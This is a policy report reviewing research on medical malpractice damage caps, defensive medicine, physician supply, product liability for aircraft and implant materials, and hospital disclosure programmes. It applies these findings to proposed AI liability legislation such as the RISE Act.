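According to Needleman, a 2020 draft of the article used data from 31 states between 1999 and 2010. Five of these states adopted caps on noneconomic damages, which were between $250,000 and $500,000 in four states and higher in Florida. Zabinski and Black used difference-in-differences to compare 22 indicators in the five states and in states whose malpractice rules stayed the same. Each kind of injury is rare, so a study of any one of them would probably detect no effect. But if a cap leads hospitals to spend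 less on safety, many kinds of injury should become slightly more common together, so Zabinski and Black pooled the indicators. They also used statistical methods suited to a comparison in which only a few states change their law.

The draft estimated that preventable injuries rose by 16% after a cap, while malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%. Campaigners against caps often quote the 16%, but it is not the published estimate. The claim became narrower between the early drafts and publication. Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law* reproduces an early abstract that reported "consistent evidence that patient safety generally falls". According to a summary by Zabinski's employer, the consulting firm Bates White, the published article found an increase in "certain non-fatal" events. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe the published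 result as a rise in non-fatal incidents and no detectable change in deaths after a hospital stay.

A 16% increase in injuries is surprisingly large, even for a draft estimate. In the New York study of hospital records, negligence caused 27.6% of the injuries from treatment. If caps affect only negligent injuries, and those make up the same share of the Patient Safety Indicators, negligent injuries would have to rise by 58% to raise the total by 16%. The share may be higher because the indicators concentrate on preventable harm. But even if it were half, negligent injuries would have to rise by 32% in response to a 31% fall in payments, most of which came from insurers. It is believable that caps increase injuries, especially in hospitals that pay their own claims, but data from five states are not enough to support an effect this large.

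Needleman nevertheless used the 16% to estimate what California would save by dropping its cap. He took $1.5 billion in state health insurance payments linked to preventable injuries and calculated a saving of 16%, or $245 million. But reversing a 16% rise takes a fall of only 14%, or about $211 million. The estimate is also based on the assumption that hospitals that have worked under a cap since 1975 would respond to its removal as strongly as hospitals in the five states responded to new caps.

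Recorded injuries could also have risen for reasons other than carelessness. The indicators are based on hospital records, and staff who worry less about lawsuits might record complications more fully. Caps may also bring less able doctors into a state, which would leave patients worse off without the existing doctors becoming any less careful.

According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, Cotet (2012) found that deaths from medical and surgical complications rose after damage caps, even though patients had fewer operations and hospital admissions. More deaths from fewer operations would mean that the average operation had become more dangerous. Either care got worse, or surgeons who feared lawsuits less accepted sicker patients, some of whom would have died without surgery. Cotet's result could still be consistent with the studies that found no change in overall mortality, because complications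 cause a small share of all deaths and a rise in them might not show up in the total.

### Births and shared blame

*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) found that two reforms meant to limit liability had opposite effects on births. After states limited joint and several liability, doctors performed fewer caesareans and mothers had fewer complications in labour. After states adopted damage caps, doctors performed more caesareans, and complications rose in some statistical models, according to the extract in Healthcare Economist's *Tort reform and birth outcomes* (2008).

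The result for limits on joint and several liability looks odd, since these limits help defendants. A hypothetical case shows how it could happen. A jury awards $1 million for a birth injury and assigns 80% of the fault to the obstetrician, who has $500,000 of insurance, and 20% to the hospital. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $1 million from the hospital, so the patient's lawyer has little reason to concentrate on the doctor. The hospital can then ask the obstetrician for $800,000, but will probably get no more than the $500,000 covered by insurance.

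If the state makes each defendant pay only its own share, the hospital owes $200,000 and the patient's lawyer has to seek the rest from the obstetrician. The patient may end up with only $700,000. Total payments fall, but the obstetrician, who could have prevented the injury, becomes the main target of the suit and faces more liability than before. The hospital has less reason to supervise the obstetrician, so the reform will improve safety only if the obstetrician's own care matters more than the hospital's.

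Currie and MacLeod checked their findings by separating high-risk births from the rest. Doctors have less choice about how to deliver a baby in a high-risk birth, so a change in the law should matter less there, and it did. The rise in caesareans after caps is also hard to reconcile with the view that fear of lawsuits drives unnecessary surgery, since on that view caps should have reduced caesareans.

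Other research supports the finding on joint and several liability better than the finding on caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio list nine results on how limits on joint and several liability affected births. Six of them, from only four studies, showed better outcomes, three showed no difference and none showed worse outcomes. Most studies of whether caps increased infant deaths or birth complications found no change.

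Limiting liability for AI can likewise increase the incentive to take care if it moves the cost to the party best able to prevent the harm. Extending liability can weaken that incentive. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make several developers jointly and severally liable, which protects victims when one of them is bankrupt but lets a careless small firm rely on a richer one to pay.

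### Changing the standard instead of the price

A damage cap limits how much a careless doctor can owe without changing what counts as careless. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, studied laws that changed what counts as careless instead. Courts in many states used to judge a doctor by the customary practice of other doctors in the same area, so a doctor in a region with poor habits could meet the legal standard by following them. Over time, most states replaced this local standard with a national one. Frakes and Jena compare the change to lowering a speed limit, and a damage cap to reducing the fine for speeding.

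About 16 states made the switch between 1977 and 2005. Where care had been worse than the national average, the new rule demanded more of doctors. Where it had been better, the rule arguably demanded less. Frakes and Jena followed four measures in national surveys of hospital records:

- deaths among patients admitted for conditions such as heart attack and stroke, which always require a hospital stay;
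- avoidable admissions, such as for a ruptured appendix, which suggest poor care outside the hospital;
- severe tears during childbirth;
- preventable complications of labour, such as excessive bleeding.

In their 2015 draft, Frakes and Jena also estimated the effect of caps on the same measures. The table gives their most demanding estimates, which allow each state to have its own long-term trend, and converts them from changes in logarithms to percentages.

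| Measure | National standard adopted in a state with poor care | Cap on noneconomic damages (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from selected conditions | −10% (not significant) | −4% (−9 to +2) |
| Avoidable admissions | −29% | −3% (−8 to +1) |
| Severe tears in childbirth | −26% (not significant) | −5% (−13 to +5) |
| Preventable complications of labour | −34% | −1% (−7 to +6) |

All four measures improved after states with poor care adopted the national standard, and all four improvements were statistically significant in the simplest model. Frakes and Jena found that these states began to catch up only when the law changed, which makes it less likely that they improved just because regions with unusually bad results tend to. In states that already had good care, quality did not clearly fall. Deaths there rose, but mostly before the new rule took effect.

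Caps had no clear effect on any of the four measures, though the estimates lean slightly towards better care. Frakes and Jena also contradict part of what Currie and MacLeod found, because they saw no change in the same kind of birth complications after either caps or limits on joint and several liability.

Frakes and Jena think caps made little difference because courts judge doctors by the profession's usual practice. A doctor who follows that practice is already safe from most suits and has no reason to abandon it when the penalty falls. A cap should matter most to doctors who are unsure what a court would call careless, but they can't learn from it how to do better.

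In the states that improved, the national standard exposed doctors to claims for care that the old local standard would have excused. Courtemanche and Garuccio instead summarise this study as showing the effect of raising "the standard required to show malpractice", as if the national standard protected doctors, and suggest that the improvement may reflect a previous shortage of doctors. The study is better evidence that malpractice law can raise the quality of care than that weakening that law does no harm.

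A 29% fall in avoidable admissions is a lot to expect from a change in how courts define negligence, so the improvements deserve some suspicion. The published abstract says only that quality "may improve". Part of the effect may have come through teaching and hospital policy rather than fear of paying damages, since a national standard gives hospital lawyers and medical societies a reason to tell doctors what others do elsewhere.

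### Defensive medicine and health spending

Supporters of caps on damages also argue that fear of lawsuits leads doctors to practise defensive medicine, which means ordering tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from a suit. The same fear may lead doctors to avoid risky patients and procedures. Extra tests and treatments raise spending while avoidance lowers it, so a cap that reduces both could lower or raise total spending.

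Kessler and McClellan found in 1996 that hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 4–5% in states that adopted caps on damages and similar reforms in the 1980s, and that the patients' outcomes were no worse. Later studies have not agreed on the size of the fall. The Congressional Budget Office first estimated a similar 5.2% fall in Medicare's hospital spending, but after it accounted for earlier differences in hospital prices, the estimate shrank to 1.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

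*Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2017), a draft of an article published in 2019, used records of about 2 million Medicare patients a year from 1999 to 2011 to compare nine states that adopted damage caps in 2002–2005 with 20 that had none. It compared patients in the same postal area before and after the cap, and adjusted for age and existing illnesses. Medicare sets its prices largely at the national level, so changes in spending mostly reflect how much care patients received.

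Heart stress tests, which record how the heart copes with exercise, became more common after caps. CT and MRI scans also became more common in most of the models, typically by 4–6%. Spending on laboratory tests and scans rose by about 4–5%, and Medicare's spending on doctors' services rose by 2–4%. Heart operations and other invasive procedures fell or stayed the same. Hospital spending and deaths showed no consistent change.

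A companion paper on heart disease offers an explanation. Doctors can check for blocked arteries with a stress test, which is safe but leaves some doubt, or by threading a tube into the heart, which is more certain but invasive. After states adopted caps, the total number of patients checked did not change, but doctors used the stress test first more often and sent fewer patients on to the invasive test. Moghtaderi and colleagues suggest that doctors had become more willing to accept an uncertain result. Liability seems to have caused some unnecessary heart procedures, although reducing it did not save Medicare money.

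Military hospitals provide a more extreme test than any cap, because active-duty service members cannot sue over careless treatment there, while their spouses and children can. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Frakes and Gruber found that this immunity reduced diagnostic procedures and hospital spending. It increased caesareans, as Currie and MacLeod had found for caps, but had no detectable effect on the health of mothers and babies.

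Supporters of the RISE Act could fairly cite this result, since the Act would give developers immunity rather than a cap on damages, but the result is weaker support than it looks. When a soldier's wife sues over her treatment, she sues the federal government and her doctor does not pay, so the immunity removes much less personal risk than it would for a doctor in private practice. Military doctors also answer to an employer that can discipline them whether or not the patient can sue, and a software company has no employer to do this.

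### What a finding of no effect can mean

Most research on damage caps and patient injuries finds no statistically significant effect. This can have several explanations, which support different policies.

The studies may be too imprecise to detect an increase in negligent injuries. Suppose a cap makes these injuries 20% more common. If negligence causes 27.6% of injuries from treatment, as in New York, the total number of injuries rises by 5.5%. The confidence interval for labour complications in Frakes and Jena's study runs up to a 6% rise, so a study like theirs could miss an increase of that size. An increase in deaths would be even harder to detect. If negligence causes 5% of deaths among patients with heart attacks and strokes, a 20% increase in negligent deaths raises the total by 1%, well inside the study's interval for deaths. In New York in 1984, a 20% increase would have meant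 about 5,400 more negligent injuries and 1,400 more deaths from negligence.

Needleman makes a version of this argument against the 2020 review, which he says treated a lack of statistical significance as a lack of effect. He adds that all but one of the studies of legal reforms gave estimates consistent with worse care when liability fell. But most of Frakes and Jena's estimates for caps pointed towards slightly better care. His claim can therefore be true only if "consistent with" means that the margin of error includes some harm, which is true of almost any imprecise study.

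Alternatively, liability may not have deterred much harm in the first place. Sage and Underhill point out that doctors care about their patients and their reputations whatever the law says, and that research attributes medical errors more to badly organised hospitals than to inattentive individuals. If a nurse gives the wrong drug because two packages look alike, the threat of a suit against her will not change the packaging. If this explanation is right, caps do little harm to patients because suits against individuals did little to protect them.

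Or the law may have changed too little for anyone to respond. Sage and Underhill say that doctors tend to know their state's malpractice law poorly, and that their fear of suits barely varies with their real risk. A surgeon who has not heard of the cap will not take less care because of it. Caps also don't limit economic damages, and the old rules still apply to cases already under way.

Legislators can safely weaken liability if doctors would be just as careful without it. But if doctors hardly noticed the change in the law, the studies don't show what would happen after a change they did notice. Frakes and Jena found that care improved where the legal standard rose, which is evidence against the idea that doctors ignore the law altogether.

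### How insurance hides the cost of carelessness

Doctors' insurance is another reason to expect caps to have little effect on injuries. Suppose a specialty has 1,000 insured doctors in one state, and one of them causes five negligent injuries a year. In the example from the start of this report, each negligent injury leads to an average of $3,600 in payments, because so few of the injured claim. Five injuries a year therefore cost the insurer $18,000. If every doctor in the specialty pays the same premium, the insurer recovers this by charging each of them, including the careless one, $18 more.

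Suppose the state adopts the cap from the same example, and the average payment per injury falls to $1,200. The careless doctor's own share of the cost falls from $18 a year to $6. The cap has weakened the financial incentive to take care by $12 a year, which is too small a change to expect a detectable effect in hospital records.

The doctor still bears the uninsured costs of a claim, such as lost time and a damaged reputation, and hospitals can look up past payments in the federal register. If each injury has a 3% chance of leading to a claim, the doctor has about a 14% chance of facing at least one new claim in a year. If the cap reduces the chance per injury to 2%, the yearly chance falls to about 10%. This reduction is probably the larger part of the deterrence lost under a cap, and it depends on how many claims lawyers drop, not on the size of the awards.

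If a doctor's past claims predicted future ones well, the obvious remedy would be experience rating, which bases a doctor's premiums on past claims. Phelps (1978) argued for it in *Experience Rating in Medical Malpractice Insurance*, using figures on 8,000 Los Angeles doctors who together faced 575 suits a year. Over four years, 46 of them were sued at least four times. Phelps calculated that if every doctor had the same risk of being sued, fewer than one would have been sued in four consecutive years.

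That comparison overstates the case, because being sued four times in four years is more likely than being sued in each of the four years. Specialty also matters. If 2,000 of the doctors worked in high-risk fields and drew 60% of the suits, about 11 doctors would be sued four or more times by chance alone. If those 2,000 drew all the suits, about 60 would. Some doctors probably were much worse risks than their colleagues, but we can't tell from these figures how many.

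Insurers have the same difficulty. *Should medical professional liability insurance be experience rated* (1990) used four years of paid claims against New York doctors and confirmed that risk differs between doctors in the same specialty. But basing premiums on past claims would have imposed large penalties and charged different prices to doctors with the same true risk. A careful surgeon with two unlucky outcomes would pay higher premiums for years, and might avoid difficult patients to prevent a third.

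The Cato Institute's *Could mandatory caps on medical malpractice damages harm consumers* disputes the premise that insurers ignore a doctor's record. It reports that insurers charge high-risk doctors more, supervise some of them, and occasionally refuse to insure one, which can end a career because most hospitals require doctors to have insurance. This is hard to reconcile with Mello's account of premiums based on specialty and location. Both could be right if insurers single out a few extreme cases and charge everyone else much the same. In that case, the worst doctors would face a penalty but merely careless ones would not.

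Caps affect hospitals differently from individual doctors, especially hospitals that insure themselves. In the earlier example, a precaution costing $2,500 for each injury prevented paid for itself before the cap but not after it. This may be why the evidence of harm from caps is strongest in Zabinski and Black's study of hospital safety, while studies of individual doctors' decisions find so little evidence of harm.

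Most American doctors now work for hospitals or large groups, so Sage and Underhill expect lawsuits against individual doctors to matter even less. Like Mello and colleagues, they favour making hospitals primarily responsible for malpractice that happens there, because a hospital can redesign how its staff work, which an individually insured doctor usually can't do.

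## Did limits on liability keep doctors and manufacturers in the market?

Caps on malpractice damages had little effect on how many doctors practised in a state, though they may have drawn in some young specialists. Manufacturers responded more strongly to liability. Chemical firms stopped selling plastics for medical implants after patients began suing them, and makers of small aircraft resumed production after Congress limited how long they could face suits over each plane. These cases support the main argument for protecting AI developers, that liability can drive useful products off the market. The evidence is strongest for suppliers that earn little from a risky use and have little control over it. Liability also creates a market for safer technology, and states that capped malpractice damages later produced fewer medical device patents.

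### Doctors

Higher premiums give doctors a reason to move only if their income falls as a result, and some doctors can pass the cost on to patients and health insurers. Matsa (2007) makes this point in *Does Malpractice Liability Keep the Doctor Away?*, which uses counts of doctors in each county from 1970 to 2000. Caps on damages had no effect on the supply of doctors for the average resident, but they increased the number of specialists in the most rural areas by 10–12%.

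Supporters of the 2003 Texas cap made much bolder claims. During the campaign they told voters doctors were fleeing the state. Afterwards they said doctors were pouring in, and by 2011 some credited the reform with 21,000 new doctors. That figure is a running total of the licences the Texas Medical Board had issued.

*Does tort reform affect physician supply?* (Hyman, Silver and colleagues, 2015) found neither an exodus of doctors before the cap nor a surge after it. The paper used the state health department's count of doctors in direct patient care, which leaves out those still in training. Counting new licences instead credits the cap with doctors who would have come anyway, including some who left Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. It also ignores doctors who retire or leave, and includes researchers and administrators who don't treat patients.

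According to their 2012 draft, Texas had 31,769 of these doctors in 2000 and 34,432 in 2003, so the total grew throughout the insurance crisis. It kept growing after the cap, but the population also grew quickly. By 2011 the state had about seven fewer doctors per 100,000 people than its earlier trend and the size of its economy predicted. The share of doctors leaving practice rose from 3.2% in 2000 to 5.9% in 2003, and peaked at 6.9% in 2005, two years after the reform. Hyman and colleagues think jobs and the number of insured patients matter more to doctors than the malpractice climate, and they don't blame the cap for the shortfall or the departures.

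The Texas result is informative because the reform was drastic. Payouts on large claims fell from $24.39 per resident in 2003 to $5.27 in 2009, so if a cap could bring in many doctors, the Texas cap should have done so.

*Tort Reform Is Associated with Significant Increases in Texas Physicians* reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing numbers of licensed doctors. Hyman and colleagues also found that the number of licensed doctors grew slightly faster than the population, but the share of them treating patients in Texas fell from about 41% in 2002 to 39% in 2010. The number of doctors treating patients is the better measure of access to care.

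Two studies of all nine states that adopted damage caps in the early 2000s disagree. Paik, Black and Hyman (2016), in *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians*, compared these states with others in several ways, by state and by county. They found no increase in the number of doctors overall, in rural areas or in high-risk specialties, with a possible exception for plastic surgeons. Their confidence intervals were narrow, so imprecise data are a less likely explanation for this result than for many of the findings of no effect on patient safety.

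*The effects of malpractice non-economic damage caps* (Pesko, Cea and colleagues, 2017) separated doctors by age and compared the nine states that adopted caps with ten that had them throughout. In the year after a cap, the nine states gained 0.93 high-risk specialists under 35 per 100,000 people. The total gain was 2.1 per 100,000, or 210 young doctors in a state of 10 million. Stronger caps generally had larger effects. The study found no effect on older doctors. This makes sense, because a new surgeon has to choose somewhere to start, while an established one would have to give up a practice to move.

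Both studies could be right, since 210 doctors would be only about 1.3% of the total in a state with as many doctors per head as Texas. But there is reason to doubt the gain. Many specialists under 35 are still in training, and the number of funded hospital posts largely determines how many trainees a state has. If the count included them, some of the increase may have nothing to do with caps. The comparison with ten other states could also be misleading if those states' own caps were still attracting doctors during the study.

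Earlier research found at most modest gains in the number of doctors. Encinosa and Hellinger (2005) reported that counties in states with caps had 2.2% more doctors per head, but they weighted every county equally, and 72% of counties are rural. Hyman and colleagues calculate that this implies a statewide gain of only about 0.5%, because about four-fifths of the population lives in urban counties. Kessler, Sage and Becker (2005) found a gain of 3.3% after three years, but did not adjust for trends that began before the caps.

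*The effects of medical malpractice tort reform on physician supply* (Baum, 2020) found few significant effects from caps between 2009 and 2016, perhaps because the caps did not lower premiums. Courtemanche and Garuccio's review of this literature concludes that caps increase the supply of doctors only in some circumstances, and that other reforms seem to matter less.

Caps may attract doctors who are not typical of their profession. *Malpractice Reform and the Sorting of New Physicians by Medical Human Capital* estimates how much pay new doctors would give up to work in a state with malpractice reforms. Graduates of less selective medical schools would give up $18 to $24 an hour more than graduates of selective ones, or $36,000 to $48,000 more over a 2,000-hour year. The same range applies to doctors who trained at lower-ranked hospitals. A medical school's selectivity is a poor guide to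 any one doctor's skill, but this sorting could partly explain why some hospital injuries rose after caps.

Even if a cap on damages does bring more doctors to a state, they may come from other states, leaving the national supply unchanged. The RISE Act would apply nationwide, so it could increase the supply of AI tools only by persuading firms to build products they would otherwise have abandoned, or to sell them in the United States rather than elsewhere. Evidence about manufacturers is more useful than evidence about doctors for judging whether it would do so.

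### Makers of small aircraft

American manufacturers of small private planes could once be sued over any aircraft they had ever built, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and estimate that the increase cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. Recession and high interest rates probably caused some of the fall, but Cessna and Beech said they left the market because of liability.

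When the supply of new planes dried up, pilots kept flying their old ones or built planes from kits, which are more dangerous. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. This covers only the harm from older planes, so any safety gains from lawsuits that improved the design of new ones would have to be subtracted. Still, it shows how liability can make people less safe when the alternative to a new product is an older and worse one. A hospital that can't buy scan-reading software still has radiologists, so whether its patients are worse off depends on how well the radiologists perform without it.

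In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. About 65% of the fleet was already that old. Cessna's general counsel estimated in 1997 that the company was receiving fewer than half as many new suits as before. Cessna and Beech soon resumed making small planes, and Piper, which had gone bankrupt, re-entered the market in 1995.

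Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study how owners and pilots behaved when they could no longer sue the maker. A change in liability normally affects the care taken by both makers and users, so it is hard to separate their effects on accidents. Here the maker had built the plane at least 18 years earlier, so its safety features could not change. Any sudden change in accidents as planes crossed the age limit had to come from the people who owned and flew them.

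Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 draft found that the chance of an accident fell by about 11%, both when the law took effect and when younger planes later turned 18. The draft compared planes on either side of the 18-year limit, using a sample of 20,000 from a registry of more than 210,000 and allowing for model, age and year. A test using 1987 as a false date for the law's passage found no fall. Tabarrok gives the published estimate as 13.6% in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

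People flew the affected planes less, especially at night, and retired them sooner. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, according to the draft. Most of the improvement seems to have come from modest reductions in flying, which were a loss to people who would have liked to fly.

Neither result shows that manufacturers are just as careful without liability, because Helland and Tabarrok held manufacturers' care constant. The law also left manufacturers liable for the first 18 years of every new plane. At 5% interest, a dollar paid 18 years from now costs a company 42 cents today, so ending liability after that point removes little of the incentive to design a plane well. It does remove a large cost for old designs that nobody can change. This reasoning could apply to an AI model that a developer released years ago for anyone to download. It is much weaker for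 a model that runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can still correct or withdraw it.

The accident result also depends on who controls the risk. A pilot who loses the right to sue can avoid flying in bad weather, while a patient has no comparable way to guard against an AI system missing a tumour. The radiologist, however, can check the scan more carefully.

### Suppliers of implant materials

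Medical implants provide the best evidence that liability can stop innovation. In the 1980s, Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, facing many lawsuits. Its patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the plastic.

Galasso and Luo (2022) studied the consequences in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, and their 2019 draft describes them in detail. DuPont faced 651 suits from 1,605 patients and spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each artificial joint contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from these sales.

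If DuPont's revenue was $3,000, for example, it had supplied material for 60,000 joints at five cents each. To cover its legal costs, it would have had to charge almost $700 more per joint. Makers of heart valves might have paid such a price, but suppliers could not easily charge it. They knew little about which implants were dangerous, and they sold much of their plastic through wholesalers, where an implant maker could buy the same material at the ordinary price. It was simpler to stop selling to implant makers, who provided a negligible share of the suppliers' income. DuPont refused to supply materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning withdrew in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

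Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the subject of most of the suits, to isolate the effect of the materials shortage from that of those products' failure. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It fell less among foreign firms, which could buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. The number of implant operations did not drop, so weaker demand is an unlikely explanation. DuPont continued its research on the affected plastics as before, because it had many other customers for them. The decline hurt implant makers and patients who might have benefited from their inventions.

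Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets a supplier of raw materials have a suit dismissed early if it took no part in designing or producing the implant and its material was not itself defective. Implant patenting returned to its earlier level, relative to other devices, within four or five years. Galasso and Luo treat this recovery as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, since implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered them better insurance. Patenting did not rise above its earlier level to make up for the decline, so many of the missing inventions were probably lost for good.

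Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, though this does not fully count the injuries that some of those devices would have caused. Under the 1998 Act, patients of a bankrupt implant maker can no longer turn to a solvent supplier for compensation. Unlike the law protecting vaccine makers, the Act did not create a fund to pay them.

Galasso and Luo expect AI and robotics to be vulnerable to the same problem, because many firms in these fields are start-ups that a large claim could bankrupt. A company that licenses a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses resembles DuPont in some respects. If a start-up builds a medical product on the model and then fails, injured patients will seek compensation from the licensor, which may have earned a few hundred dollars from the start-up and known nothing about the product. The licensor might then refuse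 to serve any medical customers. A rule like the 1998 Act could prevent this while leaving the start-up liable.

The RISE Act would go much further than the 1998 Act because it would also protect the company that designed the product. A developer that builds and sells scan-reading software is in the position of Vitek, which made the joint, rather than DuPont, which supplied the plastic. Even a company that only licenses the underlying model to that developer might not qualify for protection under the 1998 Act. DuPont's plastic was sound and the joint was defective, but when AI software misreads a scan, the fault may lie in the underlying model.

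### Suits against the makers themselves

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) examines what happens when patients sue the maker of a medical device. The 2024 draft followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. A company defending a large group of product liability cases, which took about seven years on average, was roughly 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Competitors selling the same type of device also slowed down, but by less.

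The slowdown did not spread to the companies' other products, even closely related ones, and it ended soon after the litigation did. The companies' patenting did not slow. Devices they introduced during and after the suits were safer than earlier ones, judged by reports of deaths and injuries, and more of their patents concerned safety.

Bad products could explain some of the link between litigation and fewer new products, since a company with a failing device might delay its successor whether or not anyone sued. So Galasso and Luo looked at changes in litigation that came from outside the company. In 2008, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that devices that had passed the most demanding federal review were largely protected from suits under state law. Suits over those devices fell, and Galasso and Luo still found the link.

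Some of the delay comes from a rule of evidence rather than the cost of damages. A patient's lawyer may be able to present a safer redesign as proof that the original was defective, so lawyers advise device companies to be careful about changing a product during a suit. The same advice would be dangerous for an AI developer to follow, because correcting the model at once may be the fastest way to protect other users. A legislature could bar the use of such corrections as evidence without limiting damages.

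### Demand for safer technology

Liability also affects innovation through the people who use a product. Suppose a surgeon can use a standard device that gives the patient $1,000 in benefit or a new one that gives $900 but is less likely to lead to a suit. If the surgeon expects suits to cost $300 with the standard device and $100 with the new one, the new device has the higher net value, $800 to $700. If a cap cuts the cost of suits by two-thirds, the standard device has the higher net value, $900 to $867, and the inventor of the safer device loses a sale. The effect reverses when the new device is better for patients but riskier for the surgeon, because the cap then makes the surgeon more willing to try it.

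*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2017) tested which effect was stronger. The 2016 draft matched medical device patents to the inventors' home states for 1985–2005 and found that caps on noneconomic damages reduced patenting by about 14%. Most of the drop came after five years. The drop was largest in fields where doctors often face claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and close to zero in dentistry and optics. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not change, which suggests that the states had not become less inventive overall.

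This study isolates the effect of demand from doctors and hospitals, because malpractice caps change what they pay and leave manufacturers' liability mostly unchanged. On average, fear of lawsuits increased demand for safer devices more than it reduced demand for risky ones.

The estimate is surprisingly large, since insurance leaves most doctors with little financial reason to respond to a cap and most devices sell nationally. Galasso and Luo explain the local effect by arguing that many device inventors are practising doctors, who design for the problems they face at work. Patents are also an imperfect measure of benefit to patients. Caps did not reduce the number of the most valuable patents, measured by later citations, and some of the missing devices may have protected doctors more than patients.

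Under the RISE Act, a radiologist would still have a reason to prefer accurate software, though that reason would be weaker in states that cap malpractice damages. The AI LEAD Act would reduce a hospital's incentive to pay more for a safer system, because the hospital would usually not be a defendant, but the developer would bear the cost of injuries directly.

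## Did early disclosure and no-fault funds work better than suits?

Hospitals that tell patients about mistakes and offer compensation have generally faced fewer lawsuits without higher costs. No-fault funds, which pay without proof of carelessness, have far lower legal costs than suits, but the American ones have disappointed many of the people they were meant to help. Nobody has shown that either approach makes patients safer. Hospitals with disclosure programmes at least pay for their own mistakes, while no-fault funds usually charge careful and careless contributors the same.

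### From incident report to offer

A disclosure-and-offer programme starts with a report that something has gone wrong. At the University of Michigan's hospitals, which began theirs in 2001, the report can come from staff, the patient, a relative or a lawyer. A risk manager with clinical experience investigates and keeps the patient informed. NAHQ's *Communication and Resolution Programs* (2021), a training handout for healthcare quality staff, sets a target of about 72 hours for interviewing staff and reviewing records, and allows 30–45 business days for deciding whether the care was substandard and whether it caused the harm.

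Massachusetts hospitals use a version called CARe (Communication, Apology and Resolution), which the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom describes in a review for Jotwell. If the investigation finds that carelessness caused significant harm, the hospital sends the case to its insurer for review, then meets the patient and family, along with their lawyer if they want one. It may explain what happened, apologise, waive the medical bills or offer money. A patient who thinks the offer too low can refuse it and sue.

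If the hospital decides that its care was reasonable, it explains why and offers nothing. Michigan fights any claim that follows.

The last step is to fix what went wrong. In 2008 a young mother died on the operating table at the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago because of an error in monitoring her sedation. The hospital told her family what had happened, apologised and paid a settlement for her children. It also changed how it monitored sedation and scheduled anaesthesia. A lawsuit might have produced the same settlement years later, but a settlement does not oblige a hospital to change its methods.

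### Fewer lawsuits at Michigan

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims against the Michigan hospitals before July 2001 with claims after February 2003, when the programme was fully running. It covered 1,131 claims reported between 1995 and 2007. Any request for compensation counted as a claim, including those that began with the hospital's own disclosure.

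| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and stays, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 visits and stays, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Other claims per 100,000 visits and stays, monthly average | 4.90 | 3.77 (not a significant fall) |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue, monthly average | $18.91 | $7.78 |

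Nearly all the saving came from lawsuits, which became rarer and cheaper. The average cost per lawsuit fell from $405,921 to $228,308. The later figures are somewhat too low because 35 claims made after the programme began were still open, compared with one from before, and expensive cases tend to take longest to close.

The study had no comparison group, and claims against doctors fell across the state during the 2000s, perhaps partly because of Michigan's 1994 legal reforms. But the hospitals' claim rate was flat from 1995 to 2001 and began to fall only when the programme started, which would be surprising if the 1994 law were responsible. The hospitals' own actuaries had forecast that the rate would stay flat until 2008. Measured against their forecast, total costs were about 39% lower from 2003 to 2008. This is a smaller saving than the 59% in the before-and-after comparison, and probably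 a fairer estimate.

The 1994 law may also have helped. Its six-month waiting period gave the hospitals time to investigate before a patient could sue, according to ASHRM, the professional society for hospital risk managers.

### Massachusetts and later programmes

Two academic medical centres in Massachusetts and two of their community hospitals provided a better test when they adopted CARe around the end of 2012. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared claims at these four hospitals with claims at similar hospitals that had no programme. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims*, the rate of new claims fell at the community hospitals and at one of the academic centres but stayed flat at the comparison hospitals. Defence costs fell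 at both academic centres.

Total liability costs, the average payment and the time to resolve a claim did not change significantly. These results are therefore much more modest than Michigan's, but they are more credible because the Massachusetts study had a comparison group.

Two other programmes reported large improvements. In Chicago, claims fell by 42%, lawsuits fell by 47%, and the average time to close a claim fell from 4 years to 2.4, according to AHRQ, the federal agency that sponsored the project. At Erlanger Health System in Tennessee, claims fell by 66% and defence costs by 51%, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Both sets of figures come from comparing one hospital system with its own past, at a time when paid malpractice claims were falling nationally.

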